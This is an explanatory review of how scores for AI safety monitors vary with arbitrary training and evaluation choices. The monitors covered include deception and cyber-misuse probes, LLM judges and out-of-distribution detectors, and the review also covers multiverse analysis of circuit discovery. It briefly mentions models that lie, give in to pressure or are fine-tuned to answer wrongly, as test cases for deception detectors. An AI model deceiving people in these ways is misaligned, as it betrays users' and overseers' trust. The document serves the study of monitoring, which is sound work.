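# How far safety monitor results depend on arbitrary training and analysis choices

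## Safety monitors and the choices behind a reported score

A safety monitor is a detector that flags unsafe, deceptive, unreliable or unfamiliar behaviour or inputs in an AI system. Some monitors already run alongside commercial language models to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Others, such as those meant to detect when a model is lying, are still research projects. Papers on monitors tend to summarise performance in a single number. That number depends on the monitor, but also on many choices by the people who trained and tested it, such as which examples they used, which part of the network they read and which random seed they used. Other competent researchers could have made many of these choices differently, and would then have published a different number.

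Social scientists have two main methods for measuring this kind of dependence. In a multiverse analysis, researchers rerun a study under every defensible combination of choices, or a sample of them, and report all the results. In a many-analysts study, they give independent analysts the same question and dataset and compare the answers. Both methods require researchers to first identify the choices and work out which are arbitrary.

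### From input to verdict

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how far an input lies from the model's training data, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the distance is large. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with learned weights. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. A text classifier uses only the model's input or output text, and estimates the probability that the text is harmful. An LLM judge is a language model that receives another model's output in a prompt, along with a question about it, and replies with a label or score.

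*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch cyber misuse. Each probe scores a request and classifies it as an attack if the score exceeds a set threshold. The prompted language models tested alongside the probes give a verdict directly, so they need no threshold.

Suppose a monitor scores nine responses, four deceptive and five honest. The deceptive ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags one of the five honest responses, a false-positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four deceptive responses, a false-negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the monitor then misses half of the deceptive responses.

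AUROC (often just AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The nine responses make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive responses at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five honest ones, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The deceptive response therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

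AUROC averages a monitor's performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A monitor that reads a million harmless requests a day with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms a day, and its operator may not care how it performs at a rate of 20%. Some papers therefore also report recall, the share of positive cases caught, at a fixed low false-positive rate.

### One probe, from data to published number

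The baseline deception probe in Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, is among the simplest kinds of probe, but building it still involves many decisions. The training data are about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false. The researchers feed each statement to Gemma 2 9B IT, an open-weight Google model, as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is the same both times, the probe can only distinguish the two cases by the instruction's effect on the activations. Both the set of statements and the wording of the two instructions could have been different.

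Researchers also have to choose which layer to use. Natarajan and colleagues tried layers 20, 25 and 31 and settled on 20. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses one layer per model for its spam and honesty probes and lists this as a limitation, since nobody knows in advance which layer represents a concept best.

A response has many tokens, each with its own activations, and the probe has to combine them into one score. Natarajan and colleagues take the mean over all tokens except the last five, which they drop so that the probe's input does not reveal whether the statement turns out to be true. Tyagi and Heimersheim compare four rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token alone and a weighted mean. In a long text, a mean dilutes one harmful sentence among a thousand harmless ones. A maximum preserves it, but also risks letting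 one odd token set off an alarm.

Another choice is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples, so without regularisation it can memorise the examples. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty, while Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed it beforehand, arguing that someone with a handful of real examples of misbehaviour cannot spare any for tuning.

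"Seed" can mean several things, which makes phrases like "averaged over ten seeds" hard to compare between papers. Tyagi and Heimersheim use seeds to reshuffle which examples go into the training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues use them to set a probe's starting weights. That matters most for non-linear probes, because standard logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear probe) reaches the same single best solution from any start. The test data also vary randomly when a model writes the responses, as Gemma did here. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, finds that the batch size and numerical precision used to serve the model also slightly alter the activations a probe reads.

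The choice of test set has a far more visible effect. Natarajan and colleagues tested their baseline probe on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model is explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 on one where the model gives in to pressure. The second score is worse than chance, which means the probe rated the honest response as more deceptive more often than not. The mean across all ten datasets was 0.689, so a paper that used only the first dataset would have reported a nearly perfect score for the same probe.

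Error rates, unlike an AUROC, depend on a threshold, and choosing one means deciding which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data (examples set aside for making such decisions). False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity 2. Other weights would be easy to defend and would give different error rates for the same probe.

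Whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on the metric. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether adding many negative examples helps when positive ones are scarce. For probes trained on emails with one to ten positive examples and tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031. Metrics commonly disagree outside safety too. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a study of 2,047 tabular datasets, the choice of metric reversed the ranking of models on 31% of them.

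All of this assumes that someone knows which test responses are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this is often unclear. A model playing a deceptive character may simply be following instructions. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing so by reflex, with no intention to mislead her. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so a false answer could be honest. Each of these cases needs a labelling rule, and different rules produce different test sets from the same transcripts.

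### Which choices are arbitrary

The choices on this list are not all interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, sort analytic decisions into three types. A decision is type E (equivalence) when there is good reason to expect the options to do the same job equally well, type N (non-equivalence) when one option is better justified or the options measure different things, and type U (uncertainty) when too little is known to tell whether the options are equivalent. The sorting has to be based on prior reasons, not on the results.

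They worry that analyses using poor options will outnumber those using good ones. Five two-way decisions give 32 combinations. If one option is better in each decision, only one of the 32 combinations (about 3%) is fully justified, and the average over all 32 is not very informative. In one of their examples, a well-being questionnaire with 25 items has a reliability (the share of its variance that is signal) of about 0.80, while a single item from it has an expected reliability of about 0.14. An analysis that gives single items the same weight as the full scale will make a real effect look fragile.

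For monitors, the random seed is the clearest type E decision, since nobody has a reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 12. A random split of one dataset into training and test halves is also type E. The layer and the strength of regularisation are usually type U, and so is pooling, at least until someone knows what texts the monitor will face. The labelling rule is mostly type N. If a probe scores 0.9 when role-play counts as deception and 0.7 when it does not, the two scores measure different things, so the gap between them is not a sign of instability. AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate also measure different things, so a gap between them is not a sign of instability either.

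When a monitor's score varies with the test data, a real limit of the monitor can be hard to distinguish from a choice about what to report. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with mean pooling on prompts of ordinary length. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts. This gap is a limit of the probe, and there is little reason to expect a different random seed to fix it. Whether a paper reports the first figure, the second or a weighted average of both is an analysis choice (Kramár and colleagues report all of them). A failure on a new kind of data should therefore not be dismissed as noise, but a headline score from favorable data may depend a good deal on how the data were selected.

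### Reporting the best of many runs

Even a purely arbitrary choice can bias a result if the researcher makes it after seeing the scores. Suppose someone trains the same probe $n$ times, changing only the seed, and the AUROCs scatter around their mean like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Measure each score in standard deviations from the mean. The highest of the $n$ scores lies below a value $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest score, and averaging $x$ over that density gives its expected lead over the mean:

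$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The expected best AUROC is then the mean plus $\sigma E_n$.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) notes that, by symmetry, $E_n$ is half the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates that gap as 3.078 standard deviations for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. Halving the tabulated values and taking $\sigma$ = 0.02 gives the following.

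| Runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Expected lead in AUROC, if the standard deviation is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.050 |

Two identical methods would therefore appear to differ by 0.05 if one team published the best of a hundred runs and the other trained once. For scale, Natarajan and colleagues' best all-round probe beat their baseline by 0.032, though they chose it on separate validation data. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) rejects "best single model" scores as a basis for comparing architectures because the expected best result depends on how many experiments a team ran.

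Roth measured the effect on 1,965 tabular datasets. For random forests, whose training is random, the best of 10 seeds beat the mean by 0.016 AUROC on average, and the best of 100 beat it by 0.026. For logistic regression the gain was exactly zero. The random-forest gains fit the formula above rather well, assuming normal noise with an average standard deviation of about 0.010. The ratio of the two gains is 1.63, which matches the formula's ratio of 2.508 to 1.539. None of these datasets involve probes, so the gains for probes may be larger or smaller.

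The amount of data also matters. In a separate experiment with larger effects overall, Roth found that picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137 at 50 rows of data, 0.056 at 1,000 rows and, on a smaller group of large datasets, 0.005 at 10,000 rows. Deception datasets often have hundreds of examples, which puts them toward the small end of that range, where the gains were largest.

A reported score is inflated when the same data are used both to choose the best configuration and to score it. A separate test set removes most of this inflation. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tries every combination of layer, four pooling rules and three regularisation constants, and keeps the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC. That score is partly luck, but the paper also reports the chosen combination's AUROC on 152 samples that were not used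 to choose it. This second score is more trustworthy, though the sample is small.

A held-out set cannot correct for selection between teams. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) scanned 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and found that accuracy differed by nearly 2 percentage points between the best and the worst. That is more than the difference computer-vision researchers commonly treat as significant. Major conferences in the field receive more than 10,000 submissions a year. If many groups try similar methods and reviewers favour higher scores, the groups are jointly searching for lucky seeds, even if each trains only once.

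## How a multiverse analysis works, shown on circuit discovery

In a multiverse analysis, researchers state the claim they want to test, list the defensible options for each choice, combine the options into specifications (complete sets of choices), run every specification or a sample of them, and summarise how the results vary. Listing the options is the hardest step, because competent people disagree about which ones are defensible.

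Multiverse analysis comes from psychology, and researchers have since adapted it to machine learning. A study from August 2026 applied it to circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Circuit discovery reads a model's internals, as a probe does, and involves similar choices. However, a circuit doesn't flag anything, so it isn't a safety monitor.

### Origins in psychology

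In 2013 three psychologists reported that women's religiosity and political attitudes shift over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. To turn their questionnaires into data, they had to make several decisions that no theory settled. One answer to the question about relationship status covered both dating and being involved with one partner. Women who chose it could be counted as single, counted as in a relationship, or excluded as ambiguous. There were also five published ways to define the fertile days, and several rules for excluding women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

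Researchers at KU Leuven and Columbia University reanalysed the data in 2016 under every consistent combination of these options, and named the procedure multiverse analysis. The original paper had reported a statistically significant effect on religiosity in its first study, but only 7 of the 120 combinations produced one. For most of the other outcomes, about half of the combinations produced a significant effect, and the treatment of the ambiguous answer made a large difference.

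*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduces a closely related method with an explicit rule for what to include. A specification has to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another one. The plot, called a specification curve, has two panels. The upper panel shows the results from lowest to highest, and the lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark under every result that used it. If the marks for one option bunch at one end, that option tends to push results in that direction.

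Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to test this. The estimates ran from one fewer death to twelve more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 of the tests gave statistically significant support.

The 1,728 results all come from the same storms, so they can't be counted as 1,728 separate pieces of evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore test the whole curve at once. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and rerun every specification on the shuffled data. They repeat this many times to see what curves look like when there is no effect, then compare the real curve with them.

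### The move into machine learning

Psychologists usually choose among a handful of options, but machine-learning researchers also have to set continuous quantities such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). A single run can take hours, so they can't try every combination. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) predict most of the results instead. They define a search space of reasonable settings and a function that scores each one. They train models at a spread of initial settings and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They then run the settings that should reduce the total uncertainty most, update the Gaussian process and repeat.

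Ordinary tuning concentrates its runs near the best score found so far, so it can give a misleading picture of the rest of the search space. In a small example using a classifier with two settings, a tuning algorithm found a single good region. With the same number of runs, Bell and colleagues found that this region was part of a long plateau, where the score stayed about the same as long as the two settings changed together.

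Bell and colleagues also examined a dispute about two training algorithms, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Some researchers had reported that SGD produces more accurate image classifiers, and others had found settings at which its advantage disappears. Bell and colleagues sampled 96 combinations of the learning rate and one of Adam's settings. SGD produced more accurate classifiers over a broad middle range of learning rates, and Adam did outside that range. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two algorithms, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions just by picking different learning rates.

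Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to algorithmic fairness. Their models predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, and their metric is the largest gap between racial groups in true-positive or false-positive rates, where 0 is perfectly fair and 1 completely unfair. Nine design decisions gave 61,440 specifications, with scores ranging from 0 to 1. Simson and colleagues then evaluated each trained model in 28 ways, varying how they grouped the races, whether they left small groups out of the test data and which part of the population they tested on. For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. A developer could therefore choose an evaluation that makes a discriminatory model look fairer.

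Running a full grid of this size takes a lot of compute, but a sample can be enough to identify the few decisions that matter a lot. Simson and colleagues repeatedly drew a random 1% of their specifications and recalculated how much each decision mattered. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with the ones from the full grid. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.53, because a small sample puts the many minor decisions in more or less random order.

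### How much of the variation a choice accounts for

The usual summary of a choice's importance is its variance share, the fraction of the variation in results that the choice accounts for. Let $y_i$ be the result of specification $i$ and $\bar{y}$ the mean of all results. For a choice $A$, let $n_a$ be the number of specifications that use option $a$, and $\bar{y}_a$ their mean result. Then

$$\text{variance share of } A = \frac{\sum_a n_a(\bar{y}_a-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

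The denominator is the total sum of squares, which measures how far the results spread around their mean. The numerator is the sum of squares for $A$, which is the spread that would remain if each result were replaced by the mean for its option.

Suppose someone trains a probe with two different prompts at three layers and gets these AUROCs.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
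| Prompt B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

If the analysis includes only layers 10 and 20, the prompt accounts for 99% of the variance and the choice of layer for 1%. Adding layer 1, where the probe is at chance with either prompt, raises the layer's share to 60% and cuts the prompt's to 27%, even though the probes at layers 10 and 20 haven't changed. The remaining 13% is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the layer.

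A variance share therefore depends on both the choice being varied and the options tested for it. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes and found that the training prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance and the layer for 2.7%. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the 2.7% is weak evidence of what would happen with a much earlier layer.

The share of variance a choice explains also depends on which cases the analysis pools. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained monitoring probes on conversations written by language models and measured how many conversations a probe needed to make half of its eventual gain. Across all the data, three choices together accounted for under 10% of the variance in that number: the model that wrote the conversations, the model the probe read, and how detailed the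 writing prompt was. But for one of the three concepts tested, whether a reply follows the user's instruction, the writing model mattered about as much as the choice of test dataset.

One bad option can dominate the calculation. In another experiment, on how batch size (the number of examples per training step) affects accuracy, Bell and colleagues estimated the main effect of the dataset at 0.83. They attribute this largely to one dataset, Tiny ImageNet, on which none of their models generalized to test images.

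Interactions between choices are easy to miss when a paper lists only one share for each choice. In the same experiment, learning rate and batch size had almost no effect on their own (0.03 and 0.02), because accuracy depended on whether the two rose together. Including interactions raised their effects to 0.19 and 0.15, though with wide margins of error. In the fairness study, the rule for splitting the data into training and test sets had a share of 37.5% and the classification cutoff had 8.1%, but the interaction between them accounted for another 31.3%.

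### How often the conclusion changes

Variance shares need numerical results. When each specification ends in a statement, such as "this method is better" or "this behaviour comes from the early layers", a more natural summary is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If $N$ specifications produce a set of statements and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

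$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, support the same statement. Suppose ten specifications split 6, 3 and 1 among three statements. The numerator is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the fraction is 0.4 and the flip rate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

To find out how much one choice contributes to the flip rate, an analyst can compare only pairs of specifications that share that choice. Suppose five of the ten specifications used one metric and all gave the most common statement. Of the five that used another metric, one gave that statement, three gave a second and one gave a third. Each group contains ten pairs. No pairs disagree in the first group and seven disagree in the second, so fixing the metric lowers the flip rate from 0.6 to 7/20, or 0.35.

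The maximum flip rate depends on the number of possible statements. With many specifications and $k$ possible statements, it is about $1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for two statements and 0.89 for nine. With two statements, a flip rate of 0.2 means that about 89% of specifications give the same statement.

### A multiverse of circuits

A language model is a network of components, and a circuit is a subset of the connections between them that is supposed to produce some behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 156 components and 32,491 connections. The behaviour was indirect object identification, a standard test case in which the model has to complete a sentence like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the right name.

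The discovery software runs the model on ordinary prompts and on altered ones, for example with different names. For each connection, it estimates how much the output would change if that connection carried a substitute value. It then ranks the connections by that estimate and keeps the top ones, and a further rule decides how many.

Mahale is interested in regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. It would be of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same model, would have filed a contradictory one. So Mahale wrote a program that converts each circuit into one of nine short statements. Each statement gives the circuit's location (mostly in the early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components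 it involves. Mahale fixed the conversion rules, the grid and the success criteria before the main run, and took every option from a published implementation.

The grid has seven choices. The last column of the table gives the flip rate among specifications that agree on that choice.

| Choice | What it decides | Options | Flip rate with it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to judge whether a circuit explains the behaviour | 4 | 59.4% |
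| Ablation operator | What to substitute for a connection's normal value | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | Which quantity to rank connections by | 7, of which 6 ran | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well a circuit has to score, which determines its size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

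Two of the ablation operators do not use altered prompts, so the corruption options apply only to the other five. This gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of operator and corruption. Multiplying by seven objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds gives 1,540 runs of the discovery software, and judging each run by four metrics and three thresholds gives 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study was testing. Excluding those runs left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

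Two of those specifications, drawn at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Before the run, Mahale had decided that the evidence would count as unstable if this flip rate was above 20%. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour comes from a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, contradicts it by attributing the same behaviour to a sparse circuit in the late layers.

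Fixing the metric lowers the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice barely lowers it. Those other choices can still affect the statement, even though fixing one alone removes little instability. For example, if the statement depended only on whether two settings matched, and one were fixed, changing the other would still flip the statement just as often.

Which choice matters most also depends on what the analyst measures. When Mahale decomposed the variance in circuit size, the interaction between ablation operator and corruption accounted for 78.8% and the metric for 0.7%. A standards body that looked only at those figures would regulate the ablation operator, but doing so would do little to stabilise the statements.

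### Circuit size and the comparison with chance

Differences in circuit size explain some of the 73.2% flip rate. Circuits in the study range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a large circuit naturally touches more components than a small one. The flip rate falls to 57.3% if the statement mentions only the layers, and to 27.1% if the analyst also compares only circuits with the same number of connections. Even in this strictest version of the test, the flip rate is still above the 20% line.

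The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. All 2,692 specifications with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, which lowers the average. For circuits of 2,000 connections or fewer, the flip rate for the full statement at a given size is between 34% and 58%. These smaller circuits are arguably more interesting, since an explanation that includes thousands of connections is not very specific.

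Circuit size also distorted Mahale's comparison with chance, which serves a similar purpose to shuffling the hurricane names. Mahale drew random sets of connections the same sizes as the discovered circuits and converted them into statements in the same way.

| | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |

Discovered circuits are more consistent than random circuits of the same size. In the pooled figures, circuit discovery misleadingly looks less stable than picking connections at random, because those figures include large random circuits. A random draw of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model, so these circuits always produce the same statement.

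The study's evidence suggests that the circuits differ in what they compute as well as in which connections they use. The median pair shares only 4% of its combined connections. Many sets of connections could carry out the same computation, but circuits that did so would succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits typically both succeed or both fail on about 60% of test sentences, and nearly all of that agreement is what their overall accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 0.015.

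### How far the result reaches

Mahale tested one small, old model on one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, but had not run it when the paper came out. The 52.3% discard rate is a bigger problem because the losses were so uneven. Only 0.3% of specifications using the comprehensiveness metric failed to produce a circuit, compared with 77.9% of those using sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness made up a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the surviving specifications. The most common statement's 41.1% share would probably be different if equal numbers of specifications had survived for each metric.

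*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) suggests that the instability is not limited to this setup. It tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a more recent Meta model, on three tasks, resampling the prompts 100 times and rerunning the discovery process on each sample. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections, and the Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 ones. The circuits also depended on the settings. In one Llama test of seven reasonable configurations, most of the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, yet some of them had less than 10% of their connections in common with the most typical circuit.

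This can be reconciled with Mahale's finding that fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, removes almost none of the instability. Méloux and colleagues compared individual connections while holding the other settings constant, whereas Mahale counted changes in a coarse statement about the circuit while six other choices varied. Resampling can replace many of a circuit's connections without moving it from the early layers to the late ones. Even the larger Llama models have only about a billion parameters, so neither study settles what happens in frontier models.

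### What belongs in the multiverse

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn against taking multiverse analyses too seriously. Gelman helped introduce the method in 2016. Their main objection concerns the estimand, the quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. If specifications have different estimands, their results need not agree, and the spread between them does not measure uncertainty about any one estimand. They cite a large political science multiverse whose results appeared very unstable. When a critic chose one clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread.

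The objection applies to part of Mahale's result. Sufficiency measures how well a circuit performs the task on its own, and comprehensiveness measures how much the model's performance drops without it, so a circuit could do well on one and badly on the other. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, the choice between them is closer to type N (non-equivalence) than to type E (equivalence). On that view, the 59.4% flip rate with the metric fixed is a fairer summary than 73.2%. Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about interventions, since changing the strength of the noise added to a prompt changes what the experiment measures. A strict critic could therefore remove more options from the grid, and nobody has worked out how much instability would be left.

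Researchers also dispute what to include even when they agree on the question. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that drew specification curves from the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association is small. The other, which disagreed with some of the choices and focused on girls and social media, found a substantial negative association. Each team had hundreds of analyses, but these did not resolve the disagreement and may have made each team's case look more complete than it was.

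Readers may also treat the most common result as the most likely to be true. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a term from a 2022 survey by Hall and colleagues of how researchers present multiverse results. The 41.1% in Mahale's study is a share of specifications, not the probability that the early layers are responsible, and adding more options of one kind would change that share.

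In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a February 2026 blog post about the same paper, Jessica Hullman adds that AI agents can now build a multiverse from a published study with almost no effort. Building one still requires knowing which options are defensible, and Hullman sees no reason why researchers would agree on a multiverse more easily than on a single analysis.

None of these authors want to abandon the method. Rohrer and colleagues think it works well for criticism, where mixing estimands can even be useful, because researchers who state a question vaguely may switch estimands without noticing. Bell and colleagues concede that the search space is itself a choice, but argue that stating a range of settings is more principled than picking one, and that it opens the assumptions to challenge. The method proved useful in the hurricane study, where the original authors and their critics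 disagreed about which storms and control variables to include. Simonsohn and colleagues did not have to settle that disagreement, because even with the original authors' storms and their treatment of storm damage, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant.

A multiverse analysis is most useful when it identifies a choice that someone can then make properly. In the menstrual-cycle study, a clearer question about relationship status would have removed one source of disagreement before any analysis began. In circuit discovery, researchers can similarly decide, before running the software, whether the circuit has to be sufficient or necessary for the behaviour. Mahale's figures suggest that this would improve consistency more than fixing any one of the other six choices, though most of the instability would remain.

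## Out-of-distribution detectors and the luck of the test split

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, unlike a circuit, flags unfamiliar inputs. Its designers cannot know which ones it will meet, so they choose other data to stand in for them in tests. The detector's score therefore depends on that choice, as well as on the seeds, layers and settings that affect other monitors. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

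### Three ways to score an input

A classifier computes a number called a logit, $z_i$, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\sigma_i(z;T)=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest $\sigma_i$ at $T=1$. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.94, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, so the second input looks less familiar. The method's only setting is the threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers usually treat this method as the baseline.

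ODIN, a method from 2018, changes the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\sigma_{\hat{y}}(z(x);T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value would make the classifier more confident in its predicted class $\hat{y}$. ODIN moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises confidence. This change is meant to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN's score is the maximum softmax probability of the changed image at temperature $T$. ODIN needs values for both $\epsilon$ and $T$. At $T=1$ the score depends mostly on how far the top logit is above its closest rivals, but at a very high temperature it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits.

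The Mahalanobis method uses the activations $\phi(x)$ at some layer instead of the output probabilities. It computes the mean activations $\mu_c$ of the training examples in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the activations spread around those means. The distance of a new input from class $c$ is given by

$$d_c(x)^2=(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

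An input far from every class looks unfamiliar. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ term measures distance relative to the usual spread of the activations. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 2 units on only the first activation has a distance of 1, but the same difference on only the second gives a distance of 4. The main setting is which layer to use. The best-known version combines several layers, using weights that have to be fitted. It also changes the input as ODIN does, so it needs a value for $\epsilon$.

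### A thousand splits instead of five

One common way to test a detector is an open-set simulation, in which researchers train a classifier on some classes of a labelled dataset and use the remaining classes as the unfamiliar inputs. The result depends on the split because some unknown classes are harder than others to distinguish from the known ones. There are 210 ways to choose six known classes out of ten, and about $5\times10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 out of 1,000. Papers usually averaged the results of three to five splits.

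Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much the result depends on luck. They first trained 100 classifiers with different seeds on each of five published splits of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The AUROC of the softmax baseline differed between splits, but it also varied a lot between seeds on the same split.

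They then ran 1,000 simulations on each of several colour-image datasets, with a new random split and seed each time. They compared five detectors: the softmax baseline, temperature scaling (the baseline with a different $T$), ODIN, OpenMax (which adds an "other" class to the classifier's output) and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages several runs of the network with random units switched off). To imitate a typical paper, they drew five simulation results per detector, averaged them and recorded which detector had the best average. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate each detector's probability of looking best.

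Five splits were not enough for one detector to win nearly every time. ODIN usually had the highest probability of winning, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had substantial chances on every dataset and metric. The most even contest was on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with a metric called AUPR-OUT, which averages precision (the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar) over different levels of recall. All five detectors, including the baseline, had more than a 15% chance of winning there, so none can have had more than a 40% chance.

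A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose detector A is better than detector B by $\delta$ on average, and each one's score varies between splits with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores on the same split. If the scores are roughly normal, the probability that B has the higher average over $n$ splits is

$$P(\text{B wins})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

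where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a true gap of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.03 and five separate splits for each detector ($\rho=0$), the worse detector wins 30% of the time. Getting that below 5% would take 49 splits. If both detectors run on the same splits and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the worse one wins 12% of the time with five splits, and ten splits are enough to get below 5%.

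Kirchheim and colleagues (2022) seem to have drawn the five results separately for each detector, which ignores any tendency for a split to be easier or harder for all of them. If a paper tests all its detectors on the same splits, the winner should therefore be somewhat more stable than the 2022 probabilities suggest.

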